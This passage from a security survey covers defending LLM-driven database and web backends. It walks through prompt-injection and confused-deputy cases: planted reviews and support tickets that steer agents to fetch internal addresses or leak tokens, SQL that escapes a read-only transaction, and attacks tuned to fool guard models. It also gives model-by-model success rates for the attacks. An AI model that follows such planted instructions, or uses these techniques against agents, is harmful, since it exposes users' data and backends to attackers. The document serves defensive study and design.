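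Su and Wassermann implemented the definition in a tool called SQLCHECK. It puts markers around each piece of user input, keeps them there while the application builds the query, and parses the finished query with the markers in place. They tested it on five applications, each written in two programming languages. It blocked all 36,848 attacks and allowed all 7,648 legitimate requests, taking about three milliseconds per query.

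The definition has gaps even for ordinary websites. In *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012), Ray and Ligatti showed that a user could type the name of a database function where the application expected a PIN. The function call would fill exactly one place in the tree, so SQLCHECK could let it through. SQLCHECK would also block a harmless query in which the application joined a file name and a file extension from the user into a single text value. They proposed instead counting any input as code unless the database treats it purely as a finished value, such as a number or a piece of text.

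Both definitions depend on knowing which characters in the query came from the user. When a model writes the whole query, there are three ways to try to apply Su and Wassermann's definition, and none of them works:

- **Count the whole query as the programmer's text.** The query then contains no user input, so it can never be an attack, even if it deletes every account. Su and Wassermann accept this result for ordinary applications, because they take the constant text to represent what the programmer intended. Nobody intended the model's query in that sense.
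- **Count the whole query as user input.** If the site allows users to supply complete queries, every grammatical query passes. If it doesn't, the site must block the London query too.
- **Count only the words that the model copied from the question.** A plain-English request for everyone's telephone numbers might contribute only the name of a table or column. Each copied name would fill its proper place, and the query would pass.

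For much the same reason, Pedro and colleagues set aside the existing tools for detecting SQL injection. A better parser wouldn't help, because the definition of injection depends on a departure from a structure fixed in advance, and these sites have no such structure.

### Whose authority the command uses

A site can still ask whether the person who made the request was allowed to do what the query does. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a definition of this kind. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, so that (user, database) is in R if the user may access the database. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a target for a user and

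(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

In their example, an employee asks an agent to list everybody's salary. The employee isn't allowed to see the salary database, but the agent is, because it also handles administrative work. If the agent runs the query, it is a confused deputy. If someone with permission to see the salaries made the same request, the agent could run the same query and it would not be an attack.

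The definition doesn't depend on the wording of the request or the grammar of the query, so it works equally well when the model writes both the query's structure and its values. It also covers attacks without prompt injection, such as the ordinary sentence that copied out every user's contact details on the job-market site. Siu and colleagues use the term only when the request comes from a logged-in user and treat planted instructions separately, although Hardy's idea is broad enough to cover both.

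Common software for building agents doesn't check this by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and the agent toolkit from Stripe, a payment company. (The "capability" in the title is a tool on a model's list, not one of Hardy's tokens.) All three let a developer limit which tools a model can use, but once a model has a tool, none of them automatically checks whether the current user may use it with the values given. In a demonstration with a simulated shop, LangChain carried out a tool call that redirected the shop's payments to an attacker's account. It had checked only that the account number was in the right format.

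A permission check would not have stopped the planted job advert that led the model to tell users there were no jobs, because everybody involved had permission to read the adverts. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor that checks only permissions, and ignores the content and amount of data, can't prevent leaks through a place that outsiders can observe if the agent has permission to send data there. As in Rajani and colleagues' result, the deputy has proper access and the attacker influences how it uses that access.

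### A ticket assistant that could fetch any address

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested the confused deputy directly with server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address that the server can reach but the attacker can't. The attack closely resembles Hardy's story, with a web address in place of the file name and the server's position inside the network in place of the compiler's permission. Server-side request forgery was also the second most common type of flaw that AgentFuzz found in open-source agents.

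Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, an application whose assistant answers questions about concerts. The assistant's model has only one tool, which sends a request to a web address the model supplies and returns the text of the response, cut to a fixed length. When a visitor asks the price of a Metallica ticket, the model calls the tool with the address of the concert's data and uses the result to write its answer.

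A separate administrative service on the same machine holds users' records, including addresses and telephone numbers, and can create and delete users and events. It accepts connections only from that machine, so a visitor can't reach it over the network, but the assistant can because its requests come from the machine itself.

The attacker in the experiment is an outsider with no password. The attacker can send the assistant messages and store text about an event, such as a review, and knows that the assistant can fetch web addresses. The attacker doesn't know the layout of the internal service but can guess conventional addresses. There were five scenarios:

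| Scenario | What went in | What the server did |
|---|---|---|
| Port probing | A message with an internal address and port number | Tried to connect, which showed whether a program was listening there |
| Data leak | A message with the address of the user records | Fetched the records, which the assistant then summarised |
| Unauthorised change | A message with an address that deletes something | Carried out the deletion, which the assistant then confirmed |
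| Blind request | A message with an address that makes a change but returns nothing | Made the change, which only a log recorded |
| Stored attack | A review with a hidden instruction, which the assistant read when another visitor asked about the concert | Fetched the internal address for that visitor |

The researchers ran each scenario ten times on each of seven models in April 2026. In the blind scenario, a trial counted as a success if the request appeared in the log. In the others, the assistant had to make the request and repeat the result to the user. A deletion the assistant carried out but didn't mention would therefore count as a failure, so the figures for unauthorised changes could be slightly too low.

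For the stored attack, the researchers also used a hardened prompt with a list of the permitted addresses and events and an instruction to refuse everything else.

### Results for seven models

The table gives the number of successful attacks out of ten. All the direct attacks in it used the original prompt.

| Model | Port probing | Data leak | Unauthorised change | Blind request | Stored attack, original prompt | Stored attack, hardened prompt |
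|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application was the same throughout, so the differences between the rows come from the models. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, while every direct attack succeeded against Llama 3.3.

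The models in between were probably reacting more to how a request looked than to what it would do. They didn't refuse the most harmful requests most often. GPT-oss never disclosed the user records but made the unauthorised change every time. Gemini 3 Pro also made that change every time, yet it refused every blind request, although the two scenarios could have the same effect on the application.

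With the hardened prompt, every direct attack failed on every model. The prompt's list of allowed addresses worked only if the model followed it, although Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian write that the list stops a bad request before the model's reasoning can act on it. The stored attack succeeded against Llama 3.3 in all ten trials because the planted review contained a false notice that the list now included the internal address, and the model accepted it. Ordinary code that compared the address with a fixed list would still have blocked the request.

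Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also conclude that hardening strengthened the attack on Llama, from six successes to ten. This doesn't follow, because they had also added text to the planted review to get around the new rules, and that text may have caused the increase. The increase could also be due to chance, since two sets of ten independent trials with the same underlying success rate would differ by at least this much about 9% of the time. The result does show that a detailed list and an instruction to refuse were not enough to protect this model.

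### Ten trials in one conversation

The trials were not independent, however, because the researchers ran all ten for each model and scenario in a single conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers. After refusing or complying once, a model is likely to do the same again. In the port-probing scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 began with long explanations and ended with refusals about a word long.

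This may be why 35 of the 42 results in the table are either zero or ten. Ten successes in one conversation could be little more than one success followed by nine repetitions. Even if the trials were independent, ten failures in a row would be compatible with a true success rate of about 26%. The table is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't reliably show how often an attack would succeed in a fresh conversation.

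The researchers also made TicketOracle vulnerable on purpose, so the experiment can't show how common the flaw is in real applications. The fetch tool accepted any address, and the internal service relied on its position in the network to keep strangers out. The tool could send only the kind of request browsers use to read a page, but the service would delete a user in response to one. A carefully built service would have required a login and a different kind of request to delete a user.

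In every TicketOracle scenario, the attacker supplied the internal address and the model only relayed it. In the job-market attacks, by contrast, the model translated an ordinary sentence into SQL that the attacker hadn't written. A signature-based control in front of TicketOracle might have caught all five attacks by looking for internal addresses in chat messages and reviews, but it would have found nothing in the later visitor's question about the concert. TicketOracle demonstrates borrowed authority well, but it doesn't show a model turning harmless-looking text into an attack.

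Mellafe Zuvic's comparison of 27 models supports the finding that models differ. The attacker's text asked for an unauthorised action and presented it as part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials and the 15 flagship models in 19%, though some models in both groups did much worse than average. The difference matters because a company with a busy customer chatbot has a reason to choose a cheap model.

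### The model or the application around it

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian place the flaw in the application, which acts on the model's output without checking it. In their view, an attack is possible only because of this flaw, although the model affects how likely the attack is to succeed. For TicketOracle, they recommend that the model name an event and the application choose the address. This resembles Hardy's remedy, since the user's words could no longer select a resource the user had no right to reach. They also recommend network rules that keep the server away from internal addresses.

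David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, attributes the weakness to the model, which he calls "inherently confusable". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he doubts that anyone can completely fix a model that enforces no boundary between instructions and data. He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider not using a language model where they can't accept the remaining risk. He also warns that there could be a repeat of the breaches that occurred after websites adopted SQL databases without protecting them. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* names Sony Pictures and LinkedIn among the victims of that period.

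Hardy's story gives some support to the first view. The compiler followed its instructions correctly, and Hardy traced the fault to the permission Tymshare had added. Miller makes the same point in the mailing-list discussion, writing that the attack "has nothing to do with confusing the deputy". The order chatbot wasn't confused either when it looked up exactly the order the customer had asked for. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have given out another customer's address.

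The stored attack on Llama 3.3 fits David C's view better. The model had explicit instructions not to fetch the internal address, but it did so because of a stranger's review. If a developer completely repaired TicketOracle's fetch tool, the model could no longer reach the user records, but it could still treat false notices in reviews as true and might give visitors the wrong ticket price.

So the two views are mostly compatible. David C expects that attackers will always be able to influence what a model writes, while Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian focus on what the application does with that output, which a developer can control. All three agree that neither a carefully worded prompt nor a model's record of refusals should be the main protection, and that ordinary code should limit what the model can do. The NCSC's later guidance on AI agents also recommends sandboxing, oversight and tight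 access controls, as Mascellino reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

David C suggests assuming that anyone who can influence a model can use all of its tools directly, and then designing for the worst result. He also repeats a rule from social media that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, TicketOracle's assistant would have lost access to the administrative service once it read a stranger's review. The rule hampers agents whose job is to read outsiders' text and then act on private data. The Record notes that the person who proposed the rule acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

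## Checking and limiting what reaches the backend

Attackers will sometimes control what a model writes, so a developer can treat its output as a careful web application treats input from an unknown user. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, lists failing to do so among the main risks of applications built on language models. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines this risk as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's output before the application passes it to other components. Because a prompt can control the output, an application that passes it on unchecked gives users indirect access to whatever those components can do.

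OWASP's main advice is to treat the model like any other user and validate everything it sends to backend functions. OWASP also recommends encoding, a strict content security policy, logging, and parameterised queries for every database operation that involves model output. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out that parameterised queries aren't enough when the model writes the command. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a chat feature produces a query that deletes every table, and such a query needn't contain any values to parameterise.

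OWASP (2026) published a newer edition of the list on 3 August 2026, in which improper output handling dropped from fifth to tenth, the largest fall of any entry. Invicti, which sells security-testing software, attributes the drop to the other risks becoming more urgent (*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026). A vote among practitioners counts for three quarters of the ranking, and a collection of recorded incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, counts for the rest.

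The entry's scope grew to include pages that automatically fetch outside content named in a reply, which is how the medical assistant could leak data through image addresses. "Excessive agency", the risk from models with powerful tools and permissions, rose from sixth to third. In a September announcement from OWASP (2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, recommends assuming that AI will sometimes be fooled and putting "enforceable controls" around what it can access and do.

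### LangShield's three deterministic controls

Pedro and colleagues built controls of this kind for LangChain and called them LangShield. The software can step in before LangChain builds the prompt, after the model returns a query, and before the model reads the resulting rows. Three of its four parts are deterministic controls. (The fourth is a second model that inspects the rows for attacks.)

Query checking uses a parser to work out a query's grammatical structure before the database receives it. The parser can be set to permit only SELECT statements, which read data. A firewall rule that looks for the word "drop" might block a search for work as a drop-off driver, but a parser identifies the word as part of a value. The parser also checks the query the model wrote, so the wording of the user's question makes no difference.

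A SELECT statement can still read other people's data, so LangShield also rewrites queries. The developer lists the sensitive tables in a configuration file, with a condition that the rows must meet. Suppose user 5 asks for everybody's email address, and the model writes a query for the email column of the `users` table. LangShield replaces the table's name in that query with this:

`(SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS users_alias`

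The database runs the part in brackets first, which leaves only user 5's row. The rest of the model's query then reads the email column of that row, so the user who asked for every address gets only their own.

LangShield makes the database run the model's query on only the rows belonging to user 5, instead of on the whole table. Whatever the query is, its result can then depend only on rows that user 5 may see. Falsely claiming to be user 2, which got past the rule in the prompt every time, no longer works, because a query for user 2's address searches a table that contains only user 5's rows. The ID comes from the login system, as it did in that prompt, but here ordinary code writes it into the query after the model has finished.

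This guarantee holds only if the developer has listed all the sensitive tables and the parser finds every reference to them. Rewriting can also give wrong answers to legitimate questions. For example, a user who asked how many people had registered on the site would be told one.

With preloading, the application looks up the user's data in advance and puts it in the prompt, so the model can answer questions about the user's account without a query. This suits small amounts of data, since longer prompts cost more and take longer to process. It's also the weakest of the three controls, because the model can still write a query if the preloaded data seems insufficient. To make preloading a firm limit, the developer would also have to remove the model's access to the table.

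Pedro and colleagues report that the controls stopped these attacks on the job-market site:

| Attack | Checking | Rewriting | Preloading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a table | Stopped | | |
| Changing a record | Stopped | | |
| Copying out a table | | Stopped | Stopped |
| Bypassing a ban on changes | Stopped | | |
| Bypassing a ban on reading others' data | | Stopped | Stopped |
| Answer manipulation | | | |
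| Multi-step injection | Stopped | | |

Checking a query took 0.7 milliseconds on average and rewriting one took 1.87, delays too short for a chatbot user to notice. The more important drawback is probably that the controls block or distort legitimate requests. For example, allowing only SELECT queries rules out a chatbot that is supposed to update users' profiles. Pedro and colleagues measured false alarms only for the second model, so the extent of this problem is unknown.

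### Read-only roles

Pedro and colleagues left database roles out of LangShield because developers have to set them up in the database rather than in LangChain, but they still recommend giving the model only the privileges it needs. A role is an identity with its own permissions, which the database checks whenever that role runs a command. If the chatbot's role may only read job adverts, the database will reject a query that deletes a table, however the model words it.

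A read-only setting in the program that forwards the queries is less reliable. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a flaw in Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL, which was meant to let agents read a database without changing it. The server put each query inside a read-only transaction, a group of commands during which the database refuses changes. However, it also accepted several commands in one string. Datadog's example has three steps:

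- **What went in:** a chat message containing SQL and a pretext for running it.
- **What the model did:** it passed the SQL to the server in a tool call.
- **What the database executed:** a command that ended the read-only transaction, then one that deleted all the tables.

The repair used a prepared statement, the mechanism behind parameterised queries, for the unusual reason that it accepts only one command at a time. A query can therefore no longer end the transaction and then run another command. Anthropic fixed the source code in May 2025 and archived the project, but never released the fixed version. In August, developers were still downloading the vulnerable package about 21,000 times a week.

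A restricted role would have prevented the deletion despite the bug, and Datadog recommends one in any case. It wouldn't have stopped one user from changing a connection's settings and making other users' queries fail, which was possible because the server reused its database connections. The repaired version opens a new connection for each call.

### Row-level security

Permission to read a table normally covers all of its rows, but row-level security can limit it to some of them. An administrator attaches a rule to the table, for example that customers may read only their own tickets, and the database applies the rule to every query from the roles it covers. According to Cockroach Labs, a database company, this replaces manual filtering in application code and prevents inconsistencies between parts of an application.

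This has much the same effect as LangShield's rewriting, but the database applies the rule itself, so security doesn't depend on a separate parser interpreting the query exactly as the database will. The database needs the visitor's identity to apply the rule. If every visitor's question goes through one shared chatbot account, the application must pass on the visitor's ID in ordinary code, where the model can't alter it.

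Mondal's *Multi-tenant LLM analytics with row-level security* describes a production system of this type, built by a company called PAR on Amazon's cloud. Several client organisations query their data through one model. The system checks a cryptographic signature on each request, uses a model to check the request's meaning, and isolates each client's data in ordinary code. These layers work independently, and the design aims to reduce the risk that one client sees another's data, even if an attacker has manipulated the model.

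### The Supabase support ticket

Row-level security is no help if the agent uses a role that the rules exempt. General Analysis, a security firm, demonstrated this in 2025 on Supabase, a service that provides PostgreSQL databases to developers. Supabase's MCP server lets an AI coding assistant run SQL on a developer's database. Willison, in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the firm's account of the attack, which took place in a customer support system. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* sets out who could do what:

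| Who | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Customer (the attacker) | Could create their own ticket and messages, under row-level security |
| Human support agent | Could read and answer tickets, but not open sensitive tables |
| Developer's AI assistant | Could run any SQL on any table, exempt from row-level security |

The attack used the assistant's permissions:

- **What went in:** a support ticket containing instructions addressed to the assistant.
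- **What the model did:** it read the ticket when the developer asked for the latest ones, and wrote SQL to carry out the instructions.
- **What the database executed:** a query that read a private table of integration tokens, and a command that added them to the ticket as a new message, where the customer could read them.

Pomerium calls this a classic confused deputy and notes that the assistant violated no database permissions. If the assistant had used the human support agent's role, the database would have blocked access to the table of tokens. A smaller leak would still have been possible, because the assistant could have read other customers' tickets.

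In its September 2025 reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, Supabase accepts that anyone who connects an agent to a live database without further safeguards risks leaking data. It also states that no customer had reported such a leak, and that the MCP server doesn't bypass row-level security, which remains "fully enforced". The row-level security claim is correct only in the narrow sense that the database followed its rules, which exempted the role the assistant was using. Supabase acknowledges that the server had a higher privilege in this case.

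Willison notes that the server's read-only mode would have blocked the attacker's way of getting the data out, because the assistant could not have written to the ticket. The assistant could still have read the tokens. Supabase considers prompt injection its main concern even in this mode. The company had also tried adding warnings to query results, telling the model not to follow any instructions in the results, but this reduced the risk without eliminating it.

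Supabase most strongly recommends never connecting an agent directly to production data, the live data of a running service, and using a test database or anonymised data instead. This is good advice for a programmer with a coding assistant, but a shop can't follow it if its chatbot has to tell customers where their parcels are. Supabase also advises developers to approve each tool call by hand, but warns that people get tired of this and that part of a call may be off screen. Supabase now hosts the server itself, which it didn't do at the time of the demonstration, and it begins the setup instructions by telling developers to read about the risks.

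### Fixed queries and ownership checks

Pedro and colleagues first recommend that developers not let the model write SQL, so that there is no model-written SQL to judge. On the job-market site, a programmer could write the London query once, with gaps for the city and the number of results, and offer it to the model as a tool. The model would turn the user's question into "London" and 5. The application would check that the second value was a small whole number and then run its own query. An attacker who fully controlled the model could make this tool search for jobs in a different city, but not read the table of users.

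Fixed queries still need an ownership check when the records are private. The order chatbot in Shah's account could have used a query like this one:

`SELECT status FROM orders WHERE order_number = ? AND customer_id = ?`

The model supplies the order number, and the application takes the customer ID from the login session. If the order belongs to somebody else, no row meets both conditions and the database returns nothing. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend this approach for all such lookups, so that the application searches only the records the current user may access. It requires customers to log in or otherwise prove their identity.

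Fixed queries limit users to questions that a programmer has foreseen. A job seeker might want to know which companies in London pay product managers more than the city's average. The chatbot could answer only if someone had already written that search or a combination of tools happened to cover it. Questions like this are much of the reason for adding a model. Datadog observes that the business needs of AI agents often conflict with traditional security measures, because agents need more open-ended tools than a conventional application would offer.

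A site can make different choices for different data. Pedro and colleagues also suggest keeping sensitive information in separate tables or databases that the model can't reach. The job-market site could then let the model query the public adverts with its own SQL, under a read-only role, and use fixed queries for anything in a user's account.

### Limits on outgoing connections

For agents that fetch web addresses, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend allowing outgoing connections only to a list of trusted destinations. The blocked addresses should include the server itself, the organisation's private network and the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address from which a server can often obtain its own credentials. The application should also convert each address to a standard form before checking it, and refuse redirects, because a permitted website could redirect the server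 to a blocked address.

Like a database role, a network rule works even after an attacker has taken control of the model, but only if it is applied where the traffic passes. TicketOracle's administrative service ran on the same machine as its assistant, so requests between them would never have reached a firewall at the edge of the network.

Network rules do much less against attacks that stay within an application. In the Supabase demonstration, the tokens left through the support ticket, a channel the system had to keep open for customers. Limiting the server's connections would not have stopped the medical assistant's image leak either, because the user's browser contacted the outside server. The corresponding control for that leak is a content security policy that restricts images.

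### Permitted actions and false answers

None of these controls stops people from misusing access they legitimately have. An employee who may see every salary can ask the model for the whole list and pass it on. An attacker may also be able to use a victim's rights through planted text. In the multi-step attack on the job-market site, the agent changed the email address of the user who asked the question. LangShield stopped this by forbidding all changes. On a site where users may edit their profiles through the chatbot, an ownership check would approve the same update, because the record belongs to the logged-in user. The site would need another step that the model can't complete, such as asking for the user's password before changing the address.

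The controls also can't ensure that an answer is true. Neither the planted job advert nor the false calculation rule in the tests by Wang and colleagues needed any forbidden SQL, so these checks would have let both through. A site can reduce the harm by displaying the database's rows next to the model's summary. Job seekers could then have read the adverts themselves, although a wrong figure in a long financial report would be much harder to spot.

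## Filters that judge meaning instead of patterns

None of LangShield's three deterministic controls stopped the planted job advert that led the model to tell users there were no jobs. But a person reading the advert would notice that part of it addressed a chatbot instead of describing a job. A semantic filter uses a trained model to make this kind of judgement about a text's meaning or its writer's intent.

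According to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps Reference Architecture*, other language models also need to check chat messages, because no regular expression can catch prompt injection. Cloudflare and other firewall companies now sell filters that do this, although CERT.at predicted that even a second model wouldn't work.

### Where the filters sit

Most of these products check the user's message before the model receives it. Cloudflare's filter scans incoming requests, and Akamai's *Firewall for AI* inspects both prompts and replies. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a similar service, with filters for prompts and responses that have adjustable confidence levels.

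Indirect prompt injection arrives in stored or retrieved content, so a filter can also check that content before the model reads it. Microsoft sells a filter, Prompt Shields, that can inspect users' messages, documents and the results of tool calls. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an email version that quarantines messages containing instructions aimed at an AI assistant.

A filter on messages has the same difficulty as an ordinary firewall, because it reads the user's message x, while the backend executes the model's output M(x). It may recognise a hostile paraphrase that no signature would match, but it still has to predict what another model will write. A filter on replies avoids that prediction, but it runs after the backend has executed M(x), so it can't prevent a deletion.

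Many of these filters are designed specifically to detect prompt injection. The plain-English request that copied out every user's contact details didn't use prompt injection, so such a filter could work as designed and still let it through. A filter on replies might detect the telephone numbers, but a user who asks for their own number gets a similar reply.

### A score in place of a signature

Cloudflare released its filter to all its large business customers in March 2026. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) explains that the filter attaches its results to each request so administrators can use them in ordinary firewall rules. The filter works alongside the existing signatures.

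For prompt injection, the result is a score from 1 to 99, and a low score means a likely attack. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* explains that it uses a score because some harmless messages, such as requests for creative writing, look much like attacks. The administrator chooses the threshold. Blocking everything below 20 stops only the most obvious attacks, and raising the threshold to 50 stops more attacks but also more legitimate messages. The CRS's four levels involve the same trade-off, but they rely on a count of matching rules instead of a model's estimate.

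Cloudflare recommends that customers first log suspicious messages without blocking them, then read what the filter flagged and adjust the threshold. Neither the announcement nor the guide to the score gives a detection rate, so this trial is also how customers find out how well the filter works on their own traffic.

Some errors arise before the filter judges meaning, when it has to find the user's message inside the web request. If it doesn't recognise the format, it scans the whole request, and a customer's name in another field can then set off the detector for personal data. According to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps*, the filter also handles only requests in JSON, a common text format for exchanging data.

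### LangShield's guard

The fourth part of LangShield is a second language model, which Pedro and colleagues call the LLM guard and for which they published detection rates. After the database runs a query, the guard judges whether the resulting rows contain an attack and outputs true or false. If the output is true, LangShield stops before the main model reads the rows. The guard has no access to the database.

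The researchers tested three versions. The first gave the guard only the rows. The second also gave it the user's question, and the third made it write a sentence of reasoning about the rows before answering. They compared these with Rebuff, an open-source detector that combines a language model with pattern matching and a search for similar past attacks. They used 60 malicious prompts that the hired analysts had written for answer manipulation and multi-step injection.

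| Detector | Detected with GPT-3.5 | Detected with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard, rows only | 55% | 98% |
| Guard, rows and question | 88% | 95% |
| Guard, rows, question and reasoning | 100% | 93% |
| Rebuff | 78% | 80% |

The extra information greatly improved GPT-3.5's results, probably because an out-of-place row is easier to detect when the guard also has the user's question. GPT-4 did slightly worse with each addition, but its three results differ by only three prompts out of 60, which could easily be chance.

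Pedro and colleagues suggest that Rebuff's rates are lower because its instructions don't mention SQL and because its search for similar attacks works less well when other rows surround the hostile text. A general-purpose filter may therefore need adapting to the data it inspects.

The researchers chose the third version with GPT-3.5 and sped it up by having a smaller model check the rows first. The guard checks them only if the smaller model finds no attack. This cut the time for the 60 prompts from 147 seconds to 64. The speedup would probably disappear in ordinary use, because nearly all results are harmless and a harmless result has to go through both models.

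The combined guard detected 99.55% of a larger set of 1,120 malicious prompts, missing five. A language model produced most of these prompts by rewording ones the analysts had written, so the set is closer to a few dozen attacks in many versions than to 1,120 separate attacks. The analysts had also written their prompts for applications without a guard, so the result shows that the guard detects attacks by people who weren't trying to get past it.

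### What no false alarms in 150 can mean

Pedro and colleagues also gave the guard 150 harmless query results, and it flagged none of them. This is encouraging, but the test can't rule out that the guard wrongly flags about 2% of harmless results, because a guard with that error rate would still make no mistakes on 150 of them about 5% of the time. GPT-4 wrote the harmless results, and real data may be harder to classify. For example, a genuine job advert could include an instruction to ignore an earlier version, or list experience in writing chatbot prompts as a requirement.

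A rate of 2% sounds low, but attacks are rare. Suppose a site handles a million requests, 100 of which are attacks, and the guard checks one result for each. Let d be the share of attacks it detects and f the share of harmless results it wrongly flags. Then

share of alarms that are real = 100d / (100d + 999,900f).

With d at 99.55%, the guard catches practically all the attacks. The number of false alarms depends on f:

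| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | About 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 1 in 2 |

At a false-alarm rate of 2%, one innocent request in 50 would end in an error message. If the site sent the alarms to its staff instead, they would have to read about 200 of them to find each attack. The guard's true rate may be far below 2%, but showing that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless results with no false alarms.

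Improving detection hardly helps with this problem, because even a guard that caught every attack would add less than one real alarm to the 20,000 false ones.

### Understanding an attack and detecting it

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*, examined more closely what models understand about attacks. Their test, PayloadSemBench, which appeared in October 2026, contains 240 items: 100 attack payloads from public collections, 100 disguised versions of them, and 40 harmless requests. Four models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max) had to name each attack's type, explain its purpose, identify any disguise and rate its severity from 1 to 5.

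The models named the right type in 93% to 95% of cases. Their explanations averaged at least 4.57 out of 5, although the grader was DeepSeek's model, one of the four being tested. A second grader, from OpenAI, gave lower averages of about 4.0 to 4.2.

They were much worse at rating severity. Their ratings matched those of the human experts in only 35% to 55% of cases, and most of the wrong ratings were too high. They correctly labelled 91 of 92 disguised attacks as disguised, but they also gave that label to about 60% of the attacks that weren't.

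In a second experiment, the models had to decide whether a request was an attack that would work. Sun and colleagues also ran the requests through ModSecurity with the CRS at level 1.

| Detector | Attacks detected, out of 117 | Harmless requests flagged, out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 115 | 30 |
| ModSecurity with the CRS | 113 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 112 | 23 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 112 | 21 |
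| Kimi K3 | 111 | 23 |

The traditional firewall detected about as many attacks as the models and raised fewer false alarms. Level 1 rarely flags legitimate traffic, so the harmless requests must have been unusually hard to distinguish from attacks, and these false-alarm rates would probably be much lower on a real website.

The four models missed eight different attacks in total. Sun and colleagues then gave all eight to every model again, with the questions from the first experiment. For four of the eight, every model named the type correctly and explained the attack well, including those that had earlier decided it wouldn't work. A good explanation from a filter is therefore weak evidence that it will make the right decision. That decision is difficult partly because whether an attack works depends on the application that receives it, and the text of a request contains little information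 about that application.

PayloadSemBench used finished payloads, the kind of input that signatures were designed for. It didn't test whether a model can recognise an ordinary sentence that a mediating model will turn into a harmful query. Its results therefore apply more directly to a filter that inspects the mediating model's output than to one that inspects chat messages.

Other comparisons of rules with trained filters disagree. Branco and colleagues report that their own trained classifier detected 96.9% of SQL injection attempts, compared with 87.9% for ModSecurity. But Sun and colleagues measured 96.6% for ModSecurity at the same level, on a mixture of attack types, so results can depend as much on the test as on the filter. *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* (May 2026) found that rule-based firewalls stopped nearly all model-written SQL attacks sent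 to them directly, while learned filters let far more through. An organisation that replaced its signatures with a semantic filter could be less protected against ordinary SQL injection.

### Deny-lists and determined attackers

In his article for the NCSC, David C tells developers to be wary of anything that resembles a deny-list, a list of known bad content to block, because attackers can always reword what is on it. He also advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk. A heading on Akamai's product page promises to stop prompt injection.

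A semantic filter is better than a list of phrases because it can recognise new rewordings, but it still relies on known attacks. Microsoft (2025) trained Prompt Shields on known prompt injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it for new ones. Cloudflare gives its lowest scores to messages that strongly resemble known attacks. A new kind of attack may not resemble anything in the training data.

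Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* objects that an attacker who can trick the main model can probably trick the model guarding it too. Fooling LangShield's guard would achieve nothing by itself, since the guard can't run queries. The attacker needs a text that the guard accepts and the main model still obeys, which should be harder to write than one that fools either model alone. Still, Pedro and colleagues list targeted attacks on the guard among its main limitations. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) report that adaptive testing, in which testers adjust their attacks to the defence, has defeated many published defences.

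CERT.at's prediction that a second model wouldn't work was therefore too pessimistic about ordinary attacks, since a good filter can catch most of them. The prediction is much more accurate for attackers who know about the filter and have time to experiment.

### The case for an imperfect filter

Microsoft calls semantic filters probabilistic defences because they make an attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out. It prefers deterministic defences where they exist because they offer "hard guarantees", but notes that reliably detecting indirect prompt injection by deterministic means is an unsolved research problem.

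A filter also makes attackers work harder, especially if the site responds to what it detects. Suppose each attempt has a 90% chance of being blocked, independent of the others. An attacker with 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. If the site suspends an account after three blocked attempts, the chance falls to 27%. Real attackers can open new accounts and learn from each failure, so the benefit would be smaller. The site also shouldn't automatically suspend accounts for indirect attacks, where the logged-in user is the victim.

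A filter's warnings can be useful even when it blocks nothing. Microsoft sends Prompt Shields alerts to the system its customers' security teams already use, so the teams can compare the alerts with other signs of an attack. Cloudflare gives the example of a suspicious prompt from an internet address that has also been probing the site's login page. Combining such signals can make false alarms much easier to manage, because few innocent users will set off both.

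David C recommends recording failed tool calls too, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures may reveal it. Deterministic controls produce some of these records automatically. When a database role rejects a query, the log records a rejection that someone can compare with the filter's score for the same conversation. Some rejections won't come from attacks, because models also guess at tables and columns they aren't allowed to use.

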